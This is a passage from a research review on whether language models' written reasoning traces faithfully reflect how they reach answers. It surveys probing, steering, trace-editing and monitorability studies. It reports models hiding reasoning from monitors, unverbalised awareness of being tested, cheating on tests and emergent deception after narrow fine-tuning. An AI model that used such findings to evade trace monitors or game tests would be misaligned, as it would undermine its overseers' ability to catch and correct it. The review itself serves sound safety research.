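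*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) uses a simpler test on newer models. It compares each model's answers to 100 school maths problems with and without a written trace. The two answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. Mehta counts a trace as faithful when the answers differ, but a model may use its written steps even on an easy problem it could solve without them.

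The figures also look unreliable. The score for Opus 4.5 rose from 27% to 89% when it wrote five traces per problem instead of one, although writing more traces shouldn't change how often each one matters. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 solved only 78% of the problems with a single trace, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 94% on the same benchmark in Kalwar and colleagues' experiment, so something was probably wrong with the set-up.

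A more general objection is that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may behave unpredictably when it continues such text, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the edited step mattered. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have reached the same result another way.

### Finding the steps that matter

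Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this problem by using only text that the model wrote itself. They stop a trace after each step, have the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that share:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after adding step a.

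In one geometry problem, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake, and the two steps read almost the same. The first time, it suspected the way it had set up the problem, and the probability didn't change. The second time, it suspected the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

Steps like the second one are rare. When Qwen3-1.7B solved maths problems in no-think mode (its visible replies still contained working), only 1.8% of the steps changed the probability by more than ten points. Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could find these steps by reading the text. Even with special training, the models did badly on solutions that ended in a correct answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, only 8% to 16% really were. Random measurement error would have limited even a perfect judge to about 72%.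 The models did better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, at 55% to 60%, perhaps because an obvious mistake is easier to recognise than a good idea.

A step can score low even when the answer depends on it. If the model would write a certain calculation every time, reaching that calculation doesn't change the probability of the final answer.

Du and colleagues also combined their method with a hint test, in which Qwen3-1.7B judged whether the writers of 100 accounts of personal conflicts were in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its traces had at least one step that noticeably changed the probability of the answer. With a hint, only 15% did, and in the other traces even the steps that mentioned the hint had no noticeable effect. A trace can therefore pass a hint test by mentioning the hint even if none of its steps noticeably affects the answer's probability.

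### Checking the tests on models with known faults

Researchers don't know how an ordinary model reached its answer, so they can't easily check whether a faithfulness test is right. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to have particular faults and checked whether their tests could detect them. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on three kinds of puzzle.

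| Fault | Training examples | Test designed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | The prompt gives the answer and the trace justifies it | Remove the trace |
| Encoded reasoning | The trace replaces numbers and key words with a code | Reword the trace |
| Hidden reasoning | The trace is about an unrelated puzzle, but the answer is correct | Substitute an irrelevant trace |

The model with hidden reasoning is the most extreme case of a trace that doesn't explain the answer. One puzzle was to find the largest "island" of connected 1s in a grid. In the researchers' printed example, the model wrote about a different problem and then gave the correct answer. Removing such a trace might still hurt the model's performance, because the model may use the extra tokens for calculation. The researchers therefore replaced the trace with other irrelevant text of the same length.

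Each test compares the probability of the model's original answer before and after the edit. For removing the trace, the score is

N = [ log p − log p′ ] / −[ log p + log p′ ]

where p is the probability with the trace and p′ the probability without it. A score near 0 means that the trace made little difference, and a score near 1 means that the answer became much less likely without it.

As training strengthened each fault, the test designed for it generally gave the clearest signal, but the rewording test's signal faded later in training on the island puzzle. The researchers also had trouble keeping the models accurate while teaching them encoded or hidden reasoning, which may have distorted some scores.

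A high score from this formula doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed the trace. If removing the trace lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 90%, the model would still almost always give the same answer, but the score is 0.83. That is not far below the 0.91 for a fall from 90% to 10%.

The faults were also much more obvious than those a developer would worry about. The prompts gave the model the answer, told it to write in code, or told it to write about another puzzle, and a person could spot two of these three faults by reading the trace. A model that developed a fault during ordinary training might write a far more plausible trace. The researchers also used the original model as their fault-free baseline, though they acknowledge that it may already have had faults.

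## Does a model settle on its answer before it writes its reasoning?

Editing a reasoning trace can show that the text affects the answer, but not whether the model already favoured that answer before it started writing. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's hidden states. Arcuschin and colleagues did this and found signs of bias before the reasoning began. More recent experiments measure how early the answer can be read from the hidden states, and some test whether that early signal has any effect.

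### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's hidden states to predict something about its behaviour. Suppose a model answers 500 yes-or-no questions and writes a trace for each. A researcher saves the hidden state from just before each trace, then sorts the states by the answer the model eventually gave. One of the simplest probes is the difference between the two averages:

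w = μ_yes − μ_no

Here μ_yes and μ_no are the average hidden states before "yes" and "no" answers, and w is a direction in the space of hidden states. The more closely the hidden state for a new question lines up with w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

Researchers often score probes by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

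A high probe score means the hidden state contains information about the answer, but the model may not be using it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions and trained probes to identify the hinted option from the hidden state at the end of the trace. For two of their three models, the probes were right more than 86% of the time. The probes stayed accurate even when the model had ignored the hint.

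Steering tests for a cause, because the researcher changes the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the original state and α sets the size of the push. Negative values of α push towards "no". If this push changes the model's answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions, the direction w affects its answer.

### Reading the answer before the first word

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used both methods on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models can follow instructions but haven't had the reinforcement learning that produces long reasoning traces. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the hidden state at the colon. The accuracies below are averages over the five models.

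| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Probe AUC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima | 78% | 80% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Judge whether an action is socially acceptable | 86% | 86% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 72% | 82% | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Deduce the order of three objects | 69% | 78% | 0.69 to 0.88 |

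On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly and the trace hardly improved accuracy. The probe did worst on logical deduction, as we would expect if the models work out the order while they write.

The sports questions are harder to interpret because the trace helped even though the probe could often predict the answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced 50 of Gemma 2 9B's sports traces with dots, 52% of the answers changed, despite a probe AUC of 0.96. But in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the dots changed at most 20% of answers.

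They also replaced traces with similar ones that implied the wrong answer. This changed 52% to 78% of the answers on the anachronism questions, depending on the model. So a bad argument could often change a model's early answer, even where the model didn't need its trace.

In the steering test, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and steered the models towards the opposite answer. For every model and task, steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering along random directions. Random steering generally levelled off at flipping about half of the answers, as expected if a model were so damaged that it could only guess. The contrast was clearest in the two largest models because random steering affected them least.

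The traces changed along with the answers. In the printed example, a model has to judge whether it is plausible that the footballer Lionel Messi shot a free throw. Gemma and Qwen models normally reject sentences like this, but after a push towards "yes", the model wrote in its trace that Messi is a basketball player, and its answer followed from that. In another case, the model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then concluded that the sports car was the newest of the three.

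Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning traces that ended in flipped answers. In a sample of 200, it found a false premise in 47 traces, a conclusion that didn't follow in 40, both faults in 108, and neither in five. The share with both faults rose with stronger pushes, so some of these traces probably reflect damage to the model more than an attempt to justify an answer.

The researchers steered the model at every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, so the steering may have changed the final word directly. That would explain a correct argument followed by the wrong conclusion. It wouldn't explain the invented facts about Messi, but the steering was also active while the model wrote those. The experiment shows that a direction found before the trace can control the answer, but not that the model had already decided by then.

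The result also didn't hold for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms and considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering had almost no more effect than random pushes, even on anachronisms. A researcher who saw only the probe result might have concluded that the model had settled on its answers to the anachronism questions before writing its reasoning.

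### Predicting a rationalization

Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for a more worrying kind of early commitment. They trained probes to predict, before any reasoning, whether a hint would change the model's answer. They used only cases whose traces didn't mention the hint. Across three models, four sets of questions and three kinds of hint, the probes' AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

They then tried to separate the cases in which the hint caused the model to give the hinted answer from those in which it would have given that answer anyway. Probes applied to the model before it started writing did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the whole trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano.

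The early probes might be detecting difficulty. A model is presumably easier to sway on a question it finds hard, so a probe that detected uncertainty could predict a switch before the model had chosen an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't steer their models, and they leave open whether the features their probes use have any causal role. Their probes were also non-linear, which makes them more accurate but harder to interpret.

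One of their measurements suggests that the hint isn't equally active throughout the trace. When Qwen3-8B answered exam questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, a probe on one middle layer identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the trace. In the middle, the probe's accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. The model may return to the hint when it is about to answer, rather than carry a fixed decision all the way through.

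### How long the text continues after the answer settles

Reasoning models write long traces, so researchers can also ask when a model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B wrote for multiple-choice questions. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states so far, prompted the model to answer immediately, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and identify which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

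On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were undecided.

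The measure is the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises over the trace and how fast Gemini's does. A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model reaches it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged behind the model even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

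Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probe's accuracy on the same MMLU questions started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Boppana and colleagues used a probe that combines the hidden states of many tokens, because a linear probe on a single token failed at this task. A more powerful probe might compute the answer instead of reading it from the model. The forced answers make this less likely, since they show the same pattern without a trained probe.

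Some of the written reasoning was genuine. The model backtracked or suddenly noticed something almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, though it was less clear whether the two happened at the same step. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens, which turns a layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities as if the network ended at that layer. They counted a model as committed at a given step if the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and compared this with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

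The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, with 58.0% of detections, was the "confabulated step", which they describe as text that continues after the model has committed to an answer. But their criterion is broader, covering any mismatch in which the probability of the correct answer changes by less than two percentage points, including cases where the text already contains the answer and the probability stays low.

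About 85% of these detections came from traces in which the model had not committed to an answer two or more steps ahead of the text. For Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses its probabilities, every mismatch counted as confabulated, although none of its traces showed such an early commitment. The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models keep writing after they settle on an answer.

Li and colleagues also tested these steps more directly by changing the traces. Replacing the text of steps that fitted only the confabulated type lowered accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, less than replacing other steps did. So the models didn't need the wording of those steps, regardless of when they had settled on the answer.

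They found that traces were often most useful where their timing matched the model's hidden states least, but this correlation disappeared without the planning task ProsQA. On ProsQA, models scored near zero when they answered directly and above 94% with a trace. A model that can't answer without writing a trace probably hasn't worked out the answer before it starts, even if the logit lens already gives the correct option a high probability.

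Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure tracks timing rather than the full content of the reasoning and may miss answers spread over several tokens. It also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that had settled early on a wrong answer would look undecided.

### Traces written with the answer in view

In all these experiments, researchers have to infer when the model settled on its answer. They can remove this uncertainty by giving the model the answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it. Developers already do this to produce training data for problems that a model can't solve.

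*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on such traces affects a model. Qwen3-8B wrote two sets of traces for the same 935 maths problems, one without seeing the answer and one with the answer visible. The researchers kept only the traces that reached the correct answer, then trained a copy of the model on each set in the same way. They also tried other instructions with the answer still visible.

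| How the model wrote its training traces | MATH-500 score after training |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1% |
| Answer visible, told to reason towards it | 78.9% |
| Answer visible, told to derive it first | 90.7% |
| Answer visible, two more neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

Reasoning towards a known answer lowered scores by 16.2 points. Telling the model to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of that loss according to Lee and colleagues, or nearly three-quarters when calculated from the scores in the table. Just having the answer in the prompt lowered scores by about a point. Reasoning towards the answer lowered scores by 27.2 points on AIME competition problems, but caused no loss on multiple-choice knowledge tests.

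In 47% of the traces written towards a given answer, that answer appeared in the first fifth of the text, compared with 27% of the traces written without it. Lee and colleagues deleted the line that first stated the answer from each early-answer trace, removing about 1.4% of the text. This recovered 83% of the performance lost by training on those traces.

After training, the model also stated answers early when solving new problems, where it had no answer to work from. It wrote longer traces than the model trained on ordinary reasoning and more often failed to finish.

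Training on post-hoc explanations helped in several earlier experiments, including those of Wadhwa and colleagues. The results may differ because those student models could answer without writing an explanation first. Here the student has to use the trace to find the answer, and text that starts from the answer gives it little practice at that.

If Qwen3-8B had settled on its answers to these maths problems before writing, its ordinary traces should have resembled the ones it wrote towards a known answer and been about as harmful to train on. They were less harmful. The loss was still 10 to 15 points when models from two other families wrote both sets of traces for Qwen3-8B, so the difference does not seem to arise only because training a model on its own normal output changes little. Ordinary traces on hard maths therefore seem to contain some of the search for an answer.

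Hiding the answer in the text of a reasoning trace may not stop the trace from depending on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more predictable each token of a trace became when the model could see the answer. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the number of words the trace shared with the answer, but made the trace depend on the answer more.

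Training on traces written with the answer visible lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 33.3%, and the instruction to hide the answer raised it only to 35.0%. Some of this drop probably comes from the subject matter, because Peng and colleagues used general chat questions with little competition maths.

### A settled answer or a first guess?

A model could settle on an answer early and still use the trace to check it. If the check nearly always confirmed the answer, cutting the trace short would change few results, and the text would look performative even though it could occasionally catch a mistake. The token savings on MMLU-Redux show that such checks add little to average accuracy there, but not that the model had stopped checking.

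A probe might also detect evidence for an answer rather than a decision. In the Iwo Jima question, the hidden state could encode that an iPhone is out of place before the model has settled on an answer. When Cox and colleagues looked for the words closest to their probe directions, they found general concepts such as "impossible" more often than labels such as "yes".

Some simpler explanations are easier to exclude. Cox and colleagues shuffled the answer options, so their probes weren't just detecting a preference for "A" or "B". Their steering results make it unlikely that the direction merely accompanies the answer, and the random pushes show that general damage can't explain all the flips. These results don't show whether the model has settled on an answer or only made a first guess. A closer test would be to steer only at the last token before the trace, or to stop steering before the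 model states its answer, which Cox and colleagues leave for future work.

### Turning hidden states into text

A probe can detect only what a researcher has trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method from Anthropic. One copy of a language model describes a hidden state in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the rebuilt state match the original, so a description that leaves out important information gets a lower reward.

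This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They used the descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down.

Tools like this matter more as models do more of their work without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in the trace. The update also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that people who read only a model's outputs and traces will therefore catch fewer problems, and considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors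 that inspect hidden states directly.

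## What does removing the reasoning show about whether it was faithful?

Removing a reasoning trace tests whether the model can reach the answer another way, while faithfulness depends on how the model reached the answer when it did write a trace. The trace may therefore have been genuine reasoning even if the model does just as well without it, and may not have been even if the model does worse.

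Someone who can add up a bill in their head may still rely on the sums they write down. If they do, copying a figure wrongly will make the total wrong too. Taking away their pen and paper would show that they can add up the bill without them, but not that they had been ignoring what they wrote.

A drop in accuracy is ambiguous too. The model may have needed the reasoning steps, or only the extra tokens, or it may not have been trained to answer directly. On one of Wu and colleagues' block-pushing tasks, a model trained to act directly did as well as one with a full reasoning trace.

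### Needing a trace and using it

Editing a trace can show whether its text affects the answer when the trace is present, which removing it can't show. The table combines the two tests, using results from earlier sections. Three cells come from Lanham and colleagues' experiments on a single model, and the fourth from Brauer and colleagues' work on filler tokens.

| | Edits often change the answer | Edits rarely change the answer |
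|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls without the trace | Algebra: accuracy falls from 43% to 28%, and a planted mistake changes 52% of answers | Chains of equations: accuracy falls from 61% to 31% without filler, which contains no reasoning to edit |
| Accuracy hardly changes | Logic: accuracy falls from 43% to 42%, but a planted mistake changes 31% of answers | Easy science: accuracy stays at 96%, and a planted mistake changes 7% of answers |

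The logic questions are the clearest counterexample to the argument that a model doesn't use its reasoning if it can answer without it. The model could answer these questions without a reasoning trace, but when it had one, it often followed it.

The same can happen with a single step. In an example from Du and colleagues, a capable model evaluating a long logical expression would reach the right answer from any point in its trace, but a wrong value for one part of the expression could still mislead it.

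On the easy science questions, the trace does seem unnecessary, but a model may have several ways to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of √144, which a model might remember, calculate or match to similar problems. They also cite research on a "Hydra effect", in which one part of a network takes over when researchers block another. An edit to the trace may therefore leave the answer unchanged only because the model had another way to reach it.

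The algebra traces were both needed and used, the best possible result on these two tests, but they could still be incomplete. A hint can influence the answer through a trace that never mentions the hint, and such a trace could pass both tests.

### Useful traces with the wrong content

Text that looks like reasoning might help a model in a similar way to a row of meaningless dots. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

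Their training traces were logs from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the square n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the distance travelled from the start, and h(n) is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The log lists each square with its two distances, so a program can check every entry against the maze. Reasoning in ordinary English rarely allows such a strict check.

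The researchers then swapped the logs between mazes, so that each maze kept its own correct path but had a different maze's log. They trained each model on 500,000 examples.

| Training examples | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | |
| Correct log, then path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Another maze's log, then path | 83.3% | 0% |

Training on logs swapped in from the wrong maze helped as much as training on the correct logs, and it helped more on some unfamiliar mazes. Among models trained on a more open, cave-like kind of maze, the one given swapped logs solved 95.4% of mazes of a new type, while the one given correct logs solved 62.1%. Models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped logs did worse than models trained on either alone, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the logs' consistency matters more than their meaning.

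The extra tokens may have given the network more room to compute, as filler tokens do. It may also have learned useful general facts about mazes from the logs, such as which squares are next to each other. Even a log of the wrong maze would contain such facts. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

This experiment isn't quite a removal test or an editing test, because the 10% score came from a separate model trained without logs, and the researchers swapped the logs in the training data, not the ones a finished model wrote. A model trained on correct logs might therefore still use their content. The result does show that a large gain from training on traces is poor evidence that their content matters.

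The content of the reasoning has mattered more in some other experiments. For example, Kopiczko and colleagues' smaller student did much worse when they shuffled the summaries of its teacher's reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar maze results with Qwen3-8B, which was pretrained on ordinary text, so the small size of their other models and their training from scratch probably don't fully explain the difference.

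### A model trained to answer directly is a different model

Good direct answers from a model that has had further training don't show that the original model never needed its trace, because the training may have taught it to do without one. In the graph-colouring experiments of Kalwar and colleagues, for example, ordinary fine-tuning on finished colourings let Qwen3-4B answer directly almost as well as it had with a trace.

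But before the fine-tuning, the same model did far worse without its reasoning trace, so it needed the trace then. The fine-tuning gave it another way to colour graphs, whereas fully masked self-distillation did not. Its success at answering directly depended on how the researchers trained it, so that success is little evidence of what the original model was doing when it wrote a trace.

Failure after training is no more informative. System 2 distillation didn't work on school maths, but that doesn't make the original written solutions faithful.

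Kalwar and colleagues start by asking whether a model needs to write the trace at all if correct traces don't cause correct answers. It might, because a trace can be full of mistakes and still help to produce the answer.

### When the task requires a trace

Some researchers claim more narrowly that a trace is informative when a model can't do the task without it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits Scott Emmons and colleagues with showing that when a task is hard enough, the model needs the trace to compute its answer and so has to reveal its reasoning.

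METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested a similar idea by making the clues in a hint test harder to use. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), Amy Deng, Sydney Von Arx and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers.

The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess. Guessing is a problem in multiple-choice tests. When METR asked Sonnet 3.7 the same science questions twice without any clue, the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. If the second attempt had included a clue, a researcher might have counted these corrections as unacknowledged uses of it.

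Some of METR's clues gave the answer outright, like the professor's opinion in earlier hint tests. Others took some work, such as counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002. METR asked each model to give the clue's answer immediately, and counted the clue as requiring a trace if the model had at most a 1% chance of getting it right.

Among 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, there were only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

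This standard is looser than the one most hint tests use. If the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, a model might write in its trace that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 to get 23. METR counts this trace as faithful in the "relaxed" sense because it includes the working, even though the model invented the dream. When the researchers required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even on difficult clues.

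METR also had OpenAI's o3 read each problem, trace and answer, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. It recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on clues the model could use without writing a trace. The prompts may have made detection easier, because they had to push the models hard to use the clues, and this left oddities in the traces. METR calls clue use a rather strained stand-in for dangerous behaviour.

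*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Emmons and researchers from several AI companies, gives a reason to expect the same result more widely. A calculation with too many dependent steps for one forward pass has to go through the written reasoning. The paper adds that people can normally understand this reasoning because models learn to write from human language. That readability is a tendency of current models and doesn't follow from their design.

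A model may think out loud because it needs to (*necessity*) or only because it tends to (*propensity*). For example, it might write "Let's hack" before cheating on a test even if it could have cheated without writing anything. Reading the trace can catch such cheating, but a trace with nothing suspicious in it isn't strong evidence that the model is safe.

Korbak and colleagues also say that the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning is fragile. More reinforcement learning on final answers could make traces harder to read, and new model designs could do long calculations in hidden states instead of in text. Models can sometimes hide reasoning from a monitor, particularly after training that rewards harmless-looking traces.

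### Traces as stored results

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, agree that models use their traces, but deny that this makes the traces explanations. They compare a model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add only one word before each reset. This person would write down what they needed to continue, might use abbreviations nobody else understood, and would leave out most of their mental work. An observer could easily misread the board, even though the person couldn't have solved the problem without it.

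In their notation, the text grows according to

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

S_k is the text after k steps, M is the model, and ⊕ appends the new token. Levy and colleagues call S_k a state, meaning the information a process needs to continue. A state doesn't have to record how the process reached it.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on. A program needs the first five to calculate the sixth, which is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42, but the list doesn't show this calculation. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well for the program but would mislead anyone reading it.

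This shows that a trace could have a private meaning, but not that ordinary traces do. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of a hidden code when they reworded traces, though their 2023 model hadn't had the long reinforcement learning that might encourage one. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human language may lead models to use words in roughly their normal sense. They still question whether the same text can be both the best way to continue a calculation and a clear account of it.

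Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, are more sceptical. They accept that parts of a trace may read like reasoning, but think this may be accidental and that users shouldn't treat it as a reason to trust the answer. They cite one of their own studies, in which people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

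They also point to a model that the maze researchers had trained on correct logs of the cave-like mazes. When the researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct paths, its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%.

The model may still have used its logs, even those that failed the check. The checker rejects a whole log for one illegal move, so a log that fails may still contain a mostly sound search. A false step can also have a strong effect, as the mistakes planted by Lanham and colleagues did. The maze results are good evidence that a right answer doesn't guarantee a correct log, but much weaker evidence that the log has no influence on the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues' main advice, to check the answer itself, doesn't depend on whether the log has any influence.

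Barez and colleagues give a different reason for denying that a trace is an explanation. A transformer does many calculations in parallel, but a line of text can describe only one at a time. They cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, in which the network combined a rough estimate of the sum with more exact arithmetic. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. But it gave that description afterwards, for a sum it could do without writing anything. The example is therefore stronger evidence against trusting explanations given on request than against trusting traces that a model needs to reach its answer.

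### Faithful enough for what?

Some of this disagreement arises because people use "faithful" for different purposes. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a textbook argument for a diagnosis can help a doctor even if the model reached the diagnosis by recalling similar cases, because the doctor needs an argument to check. They reply that such an argument can also conceal a bias and encourage too much trust, which fits the finding that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

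A monitor looking for sabotage needs to see only enough of the plan to raise suspicion. METR's relaxed standard suits this purpose, because a trace in which the model works out how to disable a safeguard is alarming whatever the stated reason. The standard is much too loose for checking whether a model marks down job applicants because of their ethnicity, since a trace could describe every other part of the decision accurately and still omit ethnicity.

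METR accepts this limit, and gives reviewing CVs as an example of a task where an improper influence may be too simple to require a trace, and so may not appear in one. This view is close to that of Barez and colleagues, who want a trace to include everything that mattered. Most of the low acknowledgement rates in hint tests also come from clues that a model can use immediately. METR found that none of the models it tested needed a trace to use the three kinds of clue it copied from Anthropic's tests, including the professor's opinion.

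### Does the need for a trace carry over to ordinary work?

The other disagreement is factual and concerns when a trace is needed. METR knew which clues required one because it tested each clue separately, but in ordinary work nobody knows this in advance. A narrow test can also be misleading, since robots lost almost nothing without their traces on LIBERO-90 but lost 17 points on the more varied Bridge tasks.

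Individual decisions within a task may not require a reasoning trace, even when the task as a whole does. A coding agent might need pages of reasoning to find a bug, then decide in a single forward pass to skip an inconvenient test. METR's result gives good reason to expect the search for the bug to appear in the trace, but much less reason to expect the decision to skip the test to appear there.

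Some evidence suggests that traces matter more on harder problems in general. Du and colleagues found that Qwen3's responses to AIME competition problems almost always contained at least one step that noticeably changed the probability of its final answer, while fewer of its responses to school maths problems did. This supports part of the necessity claim, though a step can change the answer without fully explaining why the model gave it.

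Another finding by Du and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, but it doesn't show that the model could have left out its reasoning. With thinking switched on, the share of the smallest model's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But they measured this by letting the model write the rest of its reasoning each time, so the figure shows only that the model reliably reaches the answer with a trace.

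A model's trace can be unfaithful even when the problem is hard. Arcuschin and colleagues found models using clearly illogical steps to simplify problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition. Barez and colleagues suggest that the models may have got the correct answers in such cases from memorised patterns. If so, they didn't need their traces, despite the difficulty of the problems. It's also possible that the models really did reason that badly, and the traces accurately recorded it.

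Li and colleagues offer a more direct challenge. In their tests, reasoning traces often helped most where their timing matched the model's hidden states least. On ProsQA, the planning task behind much of that pattern, one model was right 98% of the time, but its text and hidden states agreed on whether it had reached the answer at only 33% of steps. A trace may therefore not show when the model reached its answer, but this is weaker evidence about whether the model used the written steps.

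Which tasks require a trace also changes as models improve. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of Baherwani and colleagues' nested arithmetic problems with reasoning switched off, and METR used similar calculations to make some of its clues difficult. METR's finding about 2025 models could remain true but apply to fewer and fewer tasks. Korbak and colleagues expected this, and it is a strong reason to repeat the test on each new model.

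METR suggests making bad behaviour harder, so that a model has to reason in writing to do it. For example, a model may be able to invent a lie in one forward pass, but if a developer questions two copies separately, both have to settle on the same lie, which is more likely to require written reasoning.

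## Do values and habits carry over when the reasoning is switched off?

Training gives a model habits as well as skills. It may learn to refuse dangerous requests, to be honest even when honesty puts it at a disadvantage, or to share with other players in a game. A developer who trains a model in one format and runs it in another needs the good habits to carry over. There is evidence that bad behaviour learned without a reasoning trace also appears with one, but almost nobody has tested whether behaviour learned with a trace appears without one. When researchers run the same model with thinking on and off, most of its choices stay the same, and the direction in which the others change depends on the habit.

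### Bad habits learned without a trace

A model trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, for instance by deceiving users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the training strengthens a harmful character in the model, which then affects its behaviour on other subjects.

In 2025 James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B, on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine, with reasoning disabled. When they switched reasoning back on, the models still misbehaved in a broad range of situations. Kopiczko and colleagues cite this result as a precedent for their own experiment, in which agents trained with an empty reasoning block kept their new skills when they reasoned.

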